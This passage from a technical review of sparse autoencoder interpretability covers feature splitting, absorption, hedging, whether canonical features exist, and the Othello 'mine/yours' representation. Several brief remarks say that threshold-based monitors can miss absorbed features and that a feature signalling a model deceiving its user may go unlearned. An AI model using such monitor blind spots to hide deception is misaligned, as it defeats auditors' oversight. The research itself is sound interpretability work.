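They also tested the explanation by training an SAE with four learned features on artificial vectors made from four known, perpendicular feature directions. When the underlying features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader of the two but still recovered the other two features.

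Absorption can be partial when data is messier, as real data is. In one variation, the strength of the broad feature varied slightly. Its learned counterpart still fired when both features were present, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the broad feature was somewhat weaker than usual. In another variation, the narrow feature appeared without the broad one 5% of the time, and the broad learned feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. A monitor that counts a feature as active only above some threshold could miss the broad feature in either case.

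*C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to the loss, which scores the sparsity of each vector separately. The labrador's vector gets a good score if few features are active on it. That score doesn't depend on whether the same feature is also active on poodles, which matters a great deal to someone searching for dogs.

### Why a broad feature and a narrow one can't both survive

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives splitting and absorption from a single mathematical condition. He leaves out the encoder and considers which features and activations would minimise the usual loss, with its penalty on total activation, if training could choose them freely. When the loss is at a minimum, no small change to the features or activations can lower it, and this condition limits which features can appear together in a dictionary.

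For two learned features A and B, with an angle θ between their directions, the condition is roughly:

1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activation of B while A is off) ÷ (average activation of B)

The same must hold with A and B swapped. The left side is 0 if the features point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Unrelated features easily satisfy the inequality. Suppose B fires on one token in a hundred, always at strength 1, and sometimes fires while A is off. Its average activation is 0.01, so the right side is 100, far above the left side's largest possible value.

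If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", the right side of the condition is 0, because every labrador is a dog and so "labrador" never fires while "dog" is off. The condition then holds only if the two features point in the same direction, which would make them one feature. A broad feature and a narrow one entirely within it are therefore unstable at any other angle.

The reason is the same as in the worked example. The SAE can add a little of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" feature and turn down "dog" on labradors to compensate. If "labrador" appeared without "dog", the reconstruction would contain some unwanted "dog", which the "dog" feature couldn't cancel because activations can't go below zero. In a strict hierarchy "labrador" never appears without "dog", so the change adds no reconstruction error.

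Splitting removes the instability by replacing "dog" with a feature for each breed. Only one breed feature fires at a time, and Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive features are stable if their directions are perpendicular and some inputs activate none of them. Absorption has the same effect, because once "dog" stops firing on labradors, "dog" and "labrador" are also mutually exclusive. Dorrell concludes that absorption is splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others", which in this example means every dog without its own breed feature.

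The loss would break up the hierarchy even if the model represented it perfectly, so splitting is weak evidence of whether the model has a general concept. In the base64 example, the larger dictionary could lack a general base64 feature even if the model has that concept.

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. He tested all 14 million ordered pairs of the roughly 3,700 features that were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and found no violations. He also found none after including rarer features, which brought the total to 77 million pairs.

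The test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the narrow feature fires without the broad one on just a single token. The result therefore shows that this dictionary contains no strict hierarchies among its more active features, but partial absorption could still be common. Dorrell also points out that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum, and that it doesn't account for different kinds of encoder.

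The same features did break the condition on unfamiliar data. One of them responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires almost everywhere, so a grammar feature for words like "as" and "like" fires only when it does. On the English training text, such grammar features fire almost entirely when the foreign-word feature is inactive. Applying the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations, 22 of them two layers earlier and 146 four layers earlier. Using a dictionary on text unlike its training data can thus change how broad a learned feature is and which other features fall within it. Dorrell suggests using the condition as a quick check for such changes.

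### Does splitting ever stop?

In theory, if the dictionary has unlimited room, splitting continues until every data vector has its own feature or shares one only with vectors in the same direction. Suppose two learned features are active on one vector, with activations a and b. A single new feature pointing in the vector's direction can rebuild it with an activation of at most a + b, because a straight line is the shortest path between two points. Adding this feature therefore never raises the sparsity penalty. Repeating the argument for every vector leaves one active feature per vector.

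Dorrell shows that vectors can share a feature if they differ only in strength, meaning they lie on the same ray, a straight line running outward from the constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Vectors very close to the ray's starting point need no feature, because representing them would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. At this extreme, a dictionary would have a separate feature for each distinct context in which a labrador appeared, rather than one for labradors or dogs in general.

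Real dictionaries are not close to this limit, since they have far fewer features than training vectors. But some SAEs split concepts that people would never think of dividing. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Among other things, the model tracks whether this name came first or second in the opening clause, a concept with only two possible values.

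The SAEs trained on these sentences often used ten or more features for one of the two answers, even though the extra features could have represented other information. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences. These groups overlapped little and had no clear meaning.

Makelov and colleagues retrained the SAEs from different random starting points and on different data. The resulting features resembled one another more than chance would explain, which suggests that the SAEs had not merely fitted noise in their training data. They also built an artificial dataset of two round clouds of points. On this dataset, an SAE with many randomly placed features could achieve a lower loss than one with a single feature per cloud, regardless of the weight of the penalty or the amount of data. This fits Dorrell's argument about rays, since the points in a cloud lie in many slightly different directions.

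Shi and colleagues also observe that the loss can favour split features when the underlying features have no broad and narrow levels. Makelov and colleagues avoid calling this a failure, because a two-way distinction may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activity. But someone looking for that distinction would find ten meaningless fragments harder to use than the capital and lowercase "L" features, because no label would lead them to the fragments.

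### When sparsity favours broad features

So far, the pressure to use fewer features has made them narrower. It can also make them broader if a vector contains several related things at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a group such as apple, banana and pear, and ask when one "fruit" feature has a lower loss than a feature for each. (They call the merging of the three into one "absorption", which is nearly the opposite of how Chanin and colleagues use the word.)

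Suppose k of the fruits are present, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. Here the penalty is a fixed charge λ for each active feature. Separate features rebuild the vector exactly and cost kλ. A single "fruit" feature costs λ but loses the differences, which adds kα² to the reconstruction error. The two options are equal when:

λ = α² × k ÷ (k − 1)

Above this value, the broad feature is better. The threshold is 2α² with two fruits present and 1.5α² with three, and it approaches α² as the number grows. With only one fruit present there is no threshold, because a single narrow feature is always at least as good. Zhang and colleagues found that the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial cases they tested.

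A high sparsity penalty therefore favours features that can describe a vector in the fewest terms. A passage about one labrador gets a labrador feature, which makes a "dog" feature redundant, while a list of breeds may get a single "dog" feature, especially if the model represents the breeds similarly. This may be why no single level of sparsity gives features of the breadth people want.

### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

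Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but introduces a different problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE too small to represent two correlated features separately tends to mix them. Hedging comes mainly from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty.

Their simplest experiment matches the dog example. The data contained two underlying features, corresponding to "dog" and "labrador". The second appeared in one in five of the cases where the first was present, and never without it. The SAE had only one learned feature. Ideally, this feature would represent "dog" and ignore "labrador", but after training it contained about a quarter as much "labrador" as "dog".

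Including some "labrador" in the feature lowers its average error. Suppose the feature reads and writes along a single direction. If it points exactly at "dog", it copies ordinary dogs perfectly but misses the "labrador" part of every labrador, which gives an error of 1. Labradors are a fifth of dogs, so the average error is 0.2. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards "labrador" raises the error on ordinary dogs from 0 to 0.05 and lowers it on labradors from 1 to 0.55. The average falls to 0.15, the lowest any single direction can achieve. At that angle, the feature contains 0.24 times as much "labrador" as "dog", close to the quarter seen in the experiment.

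This tilted feature still fires on all dogs and nothing else, so its precision and recall are perfect. But its activation is 1.20 on labradors and 0.97 on other dogs, so a label based on its strongest activations could easily be "labradors". Strengthening the feature to change the model's behaviour would also push the model towards labradors when the aim was dogs in general.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because tilting doesn't make the feature fire more often. Dorrell's analysis leads to the same conclusion, that a dictionary with "dog" but not "labrador" must mix some of the "labrador" direction into "dog", even if the two directions are perpendicular.

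Hedging also affects features that are merely correlated, such as dogs and leads. When the second feature was twice as likely to appear with the first as without it, the SAE mixed the two under a weak sparsity penalty but separated them under a strong one. A "dog" feature with some "lead" mixed in would respond faintly to a lead hanging in a shop. When the second feature was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty made no difference. For example, if dogs and cats rarely appeared together, the "dog" feature would respond less to a passage that mentioned both. In both experiments, an SAE with room for two features learned them correctly.

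Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly in real language models, because the underlying features are unknown. They added 64 new learned features to a trained SAE and continued training it, while also training a copy without the new features on the same text. If the old features had contained traces of the new ones, adding the new ones should remove those traces. They therefore measured how far each old feature's direction had moved along the directions of the new features, and subtracted the movement they would expect by chance.

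The experiments used dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much worse in small dictionaries, particularly those with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but never reached zero. Sparsity mattered much less than size, although hedging was somewhat worse in one type of SAE when very few features were active.

Choosing a dictionary size therefore involves a trade-off between hedging, which mixes correlated features together, and absorption, which leaves gaps in what a feature covers. Chanin and colleagues think hedging affects almost every SAE trained on a language model, because even the largest dictionaries seem to leave out many underlying features, and nearly all features are correlated with some other feature. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small and large dictionaries together, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

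### Which distinctions a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary with limited room leaves out the features that would lower the loss least. For an underlying feature perpendicular to all the others, this is easy to calculate with the loss given earlier. If it appears in a fraction p of the vectors, always with strength s, then giving it a learned feature lowers the average loss by:

p × (s − λ/2)²

Representing a feature doesn't reduce the training loss if the feature's strength is below λ/2, where λ is the sparsity penalty coefficient. Above that threshold, common features take priority over rare ones for the limited places in the dictionary, and strong features over weak ones. This is only a rough guide, because real features overlap and vary in strength.

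In the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues found evidence that how strongly a model represents a concept affects whether an SAE learns a feature for it. One part of GPT-2 small represents both the name that appears once and the name that appears twice, and removing either representation has about the same effect on the model's answer. But depending on its settings, an SAE had a recognisable feature for up to 85% of the names that appeared once, and never for more than about 10% of those that appeared twice.

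The model represented the names in the first role slightly more strongly. When the researchers weakened those representations, the SAEs learned more features for the second role. The difference in strength was small, so the formula probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the SAEs largely missed information that the model relied on just as much.

Frequency matters most for specialist knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could list every London borough, but a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might include the rest, but O'Neill and colleagues tried changing the SAE's training text instead.

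The researchers trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma models processing about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the activations. The table lists some of the features they picked out from each kind of SAE.

| Medical SAE | General SAE, on medical text |
|---|---|
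| Infectious mononucleosis | Images and imaging in medicine |
| Taste sensations | The word "often" |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | The articles "a" and "an" |
| The enzyme catalase in telling bacteria apart | The word "get" and its variations |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | Blocking and obstruction |

The formula suggests why this works. If mononucleosis comes up in one in a million tokens of general text and one in ten thousand tokens of medical text, a feature for it lowers the loss a hundred times as much in an SAE trained on medical text as in one trained on general text. Features for cooking or programming barely reduce the loss in the medical SAE.

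The comparison somewhat favours the medical SAEs, because it tests both kinds on the medical SAEs' own specialty. The listed features are only examples, and the medical SAE also had some generic features, such as one for negation. O'Neill and colleagues argue that narrow training also reduces splitting and absorption, but their evidence is indirect. They measured reconstruction and how well labels predict activations, but not how often a broad medical feature fails to fire. Dorrell's argument gives no reason to expect absorption to stop in a medical dictionary, because "infection" and "mononucleosis" form a hierarchy just as "dog" and "labrador" do.

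### Frequency and usefulness

A dictionary's level of detail depends on how often an underlying feature occurs, how strongly and in what direction the model represents it, and how the loss penalises activations. Category utility also depends on how common a category is, but it measures how much knowing the category improves guesses about an object, while an SAE's loss measures distances between activation vectors. A feature that detects a faint sign that a model is deceiving its user might therefore be very useful to an auditor but hardly reduce the loss.

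People can also use several levels at once, and even the experts Tanaka and Taylor tested would still call a labrador a dog. In an SAE, activating both features for the same animal increases the sparsity penalty, so when a dictionary gains a "labrador" feature, its "dog" feature tends to stop activating on labradors.

An SAE's features come closest to experts' concepts when it is trained on specialist text. This works in medicine partly because medical writers often mention the distinctions that doctors need, so how often a distinction appears is a fair guide to how useful it is. Frequency is likely to be a worse guide in oversight, because the behaviour that worries people most may be rare in the training text.

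## Is there one correct set of features that larger dictionaries approach?

An SAE's features depend on its size, sparsity and training text. The features of different SAEs might still come from one fixed list of underlying features, with larger dictionaries finding more of the list. In that case, researchers can discover how fine-grained a model's concepts are. If there is no such list, whoever picks a dictionary has to choose the granularity and justify that choice by what the dictionary is for.

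Whether there is one correct set of features matters when an auditor looks for a flattery feature and doesn't find one. If there is such a set, the auditor can train larger dictionaries, and repeated failure would be some evidence that the model has no concept of flattery. If there isn't, the failure may only mean that these dictionaries divide the model's activity in other ways.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). It argues that SAEs of any one size do not find such a set.

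### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small. To find out what a larger dictionary adds, they moved its features into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the smaller SAE lacks a feature's information, adding the feature improves the reconstruction, and they call the feature novel. If the smaller SAE already has the information, adding the feature makes the reconstruction worse by including that information twice. They call these reconstruction features, and use them to replace the smaller SAE's corresponding features instead of adding them.

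Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

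The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, as we would expect if there were a fixed list of features and larger dictionaries found more of it. But some features in the larger dictionaries each closely resembled several features in the smaller ones, as if the larger SAE had combined them, and this is a more serious problem for the idea of a fixed list.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, with one feature for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with room for nine features can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" feature. This makes the larger dictionary sparser, but its features are less basic.

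To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four items from a list of 2,304. For example, it broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, "German" and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

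The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Absorption could also produce this decomposition, because a narrow feature that replaces the "scientist" feature on texts about Einstein will contain some of the "scientist" direction. The experiment is good evidence that the learned features were not atomic, but the model could still have atomic features that this SAE failed to separate. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

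### Training the same dictionary twice

If an SAE recovered a fixed list of features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features and a fixed limit on how many could be active at once. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one across the two SAEs. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

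The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs, each with about 131,000 features and trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. An auditor could therefore miss a clear and possibly useful feature because of the random numbers used to start training.

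In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found more agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

The unstable features mattered less to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they fire, and removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

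The individual features changed between runs, but together they covered largely the same region of activation space. Similarly, one person could describe positions in a field by how far north and east they are, and another by how far northeast and northwest. Both descriptions would be correct, because the field itself doesn't determine which axes to use. If some of a model's information is like this, the fixed list would have to contain regions as well as single directions.

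This is reassuring for common, meaningful features, but less so for oversight, where the important concepts may be rare. Barez and colleagues report that rare and context-specific features vary most between runs, and recommend publishing stability figures alongside reconstruction error.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a fixed list of features. They use "atom" to mean an underlying feature rather than a learned one. They start by assuming a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every vector is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a list of M.

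They prove that any dictionary that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least K features. If it contains fewer than M features altogether, it must sometimes use at least 2K. If it has the same size and the same maximum number of active features as the list, it must be the same dictionary.

The proof requires the atoms' directions to be distinct enough that the vector determines each atom's strength. It also requires the atoms to appear in varied combinations and strengths. Because of this second condition, the theorem doesn't contradict the blue square example. One "blue square" feature can rebuild every blue square exactly only if blue and square always appear in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, the vectors point in different directions and no single feature can match them all.

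The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. Real dictionaries are also too small to hold every atom and never reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

Under a second theorem, the recovery principle, an SAE with too few features will still learn the most common atoms if its sparsity is right and its loss is close to the best possible. Peng and colleagues compare this to building a small vocabulary, where it is better to have the words "tree" and "pavement" than a single word for the pair. The single word would save space if you always saw a tree beside a pavement, but to describe a tree on its own, you would also need a word for "without the pavement".

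The guarantee is weak because it covers an atom only if that atom is common compared with the combined total of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, making the dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only about 10 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

### Three predictions

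The theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on two different sets of texts will share the features that are common in both. It also predicts that large enough dictionaries will contain both broad features and the narrower ones inside them. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can compare texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million of these vectors.

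In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of features for the Gemini embedding model and 69% for the Nemotron embedding model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. These were the highest match rates of the three sizes in the table below. The table also shows how many features reappeared when the researchers retrained a Gemini SAE of the same size from a different random start.

| Dictionary size | Budget of active features | Matched in a second run | Matched in every larger dictionary | Matched in every larger dictionary, with a budget of 128 |
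|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% | 43% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

The second-run results help to reconcile the theory with Paulo and Belrose, who concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow. As dictionaries get larger, the share of features that two runs have in common falls from 92% to 54%, but the number of common features rises from 470 to 17,856. The number that differ rises even faster. The common features were much more likely to persist in the larger dictionaries, as the recovery principle predicts.

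To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on the pair. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similarity between the texts therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

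The third prediction concerns granularity most directly. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies: English words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each category, they chose the single best feature using half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level, the average score was highest in a dictionary of 65,536 or 131,072 features, so the broad categories did not disappear as the narrow ones improved.

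They also found 114,762 pairs of parent and child features in the largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". But a broad feature could qualify as a parent even if it was inactive in nearly 30% of the cases where the narrower feature was active. The pairs therefore show that broad and narrow features coexist, but the broad ones may still have gaps.

### Molecules

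Peng and colleagues suggest that broad features split, even if atoms are stable, because small dictionaries learn "molecules", which are features that combine several atoms. In their example, a cat activates the atoms "pet" and "cat", and a dog activates "pet" and "dog".

- With room for one feature, the SAE learns mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in. This feature fires on both animals.
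- With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". No feature fires on both animals, so "pet" seems to have split.
- With room for three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and a feature that fires on both animals returns.

Two molecules are enough to rebuild both animals perfectly if the atoms always have the same strength. The third feature is useful only when their strengths vary, as when one text is mainly about keeping pets and mentions a cat in passing, while another is about cat anatomy. The prediction that broad features return therefore depends on this kind of variation, as does the uniqueness theorem.

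The pattern appeared in words beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best "a" feature in each Gemini dictionary fired on four groups of these words.

| Dictionary size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions contained some "a". The largest dictionary kept these narrow features and also had the broad "a" feature again. The directions of the various "a" features became nearly perpendicular, with their median similarity falling from 0.14 in the 32,768-feature dictionary to 0.01 in the largest, as expected if they no longer shared an atom.

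Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to features that mix meanings. They describe one feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary as a combination of the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers and the idea of change, each of which has its own feature in the largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues do the opposite, breaking features from a large dictionary into parts that resemble the features of a small one. Both decompositions partly work, so describing one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which is more basic. Peng and colleagues assume that the features of their largest dictionary are close to indivisible, but a still larger dictionary might split them too.

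### Does the type of sparsity explain the disagreement?

Dorrell showed that a broad feature and a narrower one inside it can't both be present at the minimum of the usual loss, yet Peng and colleagues found both in the same dictionary. This is probably because the two studies define sparsity differently. Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty, the usual penalty on total activation, while Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features.

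In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, moving half of "dog" into the "labrador" feature lowered the average activation from 1.20 to 1.12. An L1 penalty therefore favors partial absorption, but a fixed budget of active features doesn't, because both features are still active on labradors. Only complete absorption frees a place in the budget, which helps only if the place is needed for another feature. Absorption therefore has little benefit when the budget is large.

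A tight limit on how many learned features an SAE may use at once can favor solutions that mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* proves this for two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together. If the SAE may use only one learned feature at a time, mixing the two gives a lower reconstruction error than learning them separately, even without any penalty on activation.

The experiments on first letters fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues gave their small dictionaries a budget of 32 and their largest ones 128. When they gave the small ones 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. The broad feature may therefore have returned more because of the larger budget than because of the larger dictionary. However, they repeated the test at only five of the nine sizes, excluding the 2,048-feature dictionary in the table above.

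This could also explain the composite features that Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 dictionaries all had the same L1 penalty and about 35 to 44 active features per token, even though the largest had 128 times as many features as the smallest. If describing a token properly takes more than 44 atoms, a larger dictionary would use its extra features for molecules such as "Einstein". Testing this would require retraining the large dictionaries to allow more active features per token, then checking whether the meta-SAE still finds parts.

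However, raising the budget to 128 reduced the share of persistent features at all three sizes in the first table above. For Nemotron, the share fell at two sizes and rose slightly at the third. Paulo and Belrose also found that features from two runs matched less when each token could activate more features. They found closer matches between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between those with a fixed budget, so the penalty that breaks up hierarchies may also make features more repeatable.

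The theoretical disagreement isn't fully settled either. Shi and colleagues note that Chanin and colleagues' proof of absorption covers one family of dictionaries and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs anything. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limits its results on splitting to the L1 penalty. But *C²R* argues that neither kind of loss distinguishes an atomic feature from a split one. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in SAEs with a fixed budget, though possibly because the budgets were too small.

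Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies is also weaker than their theorem for unrelated atoms. It guarantees that features fire on the right texts, but not that they have the right directions. For example, the SAE can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "labrador" direction and make "dog" fire more strongly on labradors to compensate. A monitor that checks only whether each feature fires would still work, but someone who strengthened the "labrador" feature to steer the model would also push it away from "dog".

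It also isn't clear how far the results extend beyond embedding models. Unlike an embedding, an activation vector inside a chat model carries information the model needs to choose its next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing a chat model's inner layers next.

### Can SAEs recover features that are known to exist?

Finding the same features in two dictionaries is only indirect evidence of atoms, because both SAEs could have the same error, such as mixing the "lead" feature into the "dog" feature. Artificial data avoids this problem because the researcher knows the true features.

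In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) made vectors of 64 numbers from 256 known features, usually combining about eight at a time. Plascencia varied the L1 penalty, the dictionary size and how many features appeared only alongside a broader one. A learned feature counted as correct if its similarity to a true feature was at least 0.95.

None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the true features. In the best setting, the SAEs matched an average of 3.6% of the features. Typical true features had a similarity of 0.5–0.7 to the nearest learned one. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with a faster and more common method, and the best setting reached 4.6%. A third of these SAEs had only 128 features and so could not have recovered all 256 true features,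 but none of the larger ones recovered them all either.

The SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly throughout by activating a share of their features 10 to 28 times as large as the share active in the true description. In some settings, nearly half of a 256-feature dictionary was active at once. With more than 100 features available, an SAE can rebuild a vector of 64 numbers even if none of those features is correct.

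Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 features raised the share of matches from 0.1% to 3.6%, a larger gain than any change to the penalty produced. This slightly favours larger dictionaries, although 3.6% is still very poor. Making narrow features depend on broad ones had little effect, and no SAE merged such a pair closely enough to meet Plascencia's definition. In a simpler case with two features, the best dictionary would in theory merge them. Trained SAEs may therefore not reach the minima that theorems describe, which is a concern for both sides of the argument.

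The recovery principle doesn't apply to these SAEs, because it assumes the learned description is as sparse as the true one. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, vectors of 512 numbers contained eight of 4,096 atoms, and the SAEs also had a budget of eight. When some atoms were much more common than others, over 90% of the features in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one.

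Compared with Plascencia's, these simulations have less crowded vectors, atoms that vary more in frequency and SAEs with a fixed budget, which Plascencia did not test. Together, the two sets of results suggest that SAEs can recover a fixed list under favourable conditions. They do not show which of these conditions matters most or whether real models meet them.

### Would people recognise the atoms?

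Even if a model has a unique set of atoms, they may not be concepts that people find natural. The theorem identifies them by how briefly they describe the model's activations, regardless of whether people can name them or want to know about them. For example, the atoms in the network that learned Othello might be "my stone" and "your stone" rather than "black" and "white".

Peng and colleagues suggest that people and models may arrive at similar concepts because both need short descriptions. They point to lists of concepts that almost every language has a word for, such as "river", "red" and "to drink". They also compared the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models and found about 11,000 features, roughly 8% of each dictionary, with closely matching activity. These included "trade tariffs and protectionism" and "astragalus and milkvetch species". People can understand both, but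 the second would be a natural category only to someone who knows a lot about plants.

A complete list would also contain "animal", "dog" and "labrador". The right level for a particular person would depend on what they know, as with Tanaka and Taylor's bird and dog experts, and on what they are trying to find out. Discovering a model's atoms would establish which distinctions are available, but people would still have to choose among them.

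## When do learned features follow distinctions that people do not make?

A broader or narrower feature helps only if the concept someone wants is somewhere in the hierarchy. The Othello network's "mine" and "yours", for example, don't turn into "black" and "white" at any level. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the categories a model or its dictionary uses and those people use. Sometimes the model itself divides the world differently from people. In other cases the dictionary cuts up something that the model represents as a whole. (Some odd features have a duller cause, such as a dictionary too small to separate swimming pools from billiards.)

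### Mine and yours

The Othello network is the clearest case of a model with its own categories, because researchers know exactly what is on the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello players take turns placing black or white pieces on an 8×8 board, and flip enemy pieces to their own colour by trapping them between two of their own. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the board or the rules, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

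Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with an extra nonlinear step had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got almost perfect accuracy by training linear probes to label pieces on an Othello board as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

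The first probes failed because the colour of a piece is the product of two quantities, t and m. The first, t, is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The second, m, is 1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. Their product is 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one.

| To move | Piece belongs to | t | m | t × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | The player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
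| Black | The opponent | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | The player to move | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | The opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of t and m. For any weights, its scores for the two black rows have the same total as its scores for the two white rows, so no threshold can separate the black rows from the white rows. The probe can still detect empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that detected these and assigned colours to the pieces at random would be right about 76% of the time, which is roughly what the linear probes achieved.

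The network's categories suit its task because it has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for trapping pieces is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the network uses these categories. They added the "mine" direction to the activations to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

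This mismatch is easy to fix once someone notices it, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black". But good researchers missed it at first, even though they knew the correct state of every square. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they all also learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

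### Whose emotion is it?

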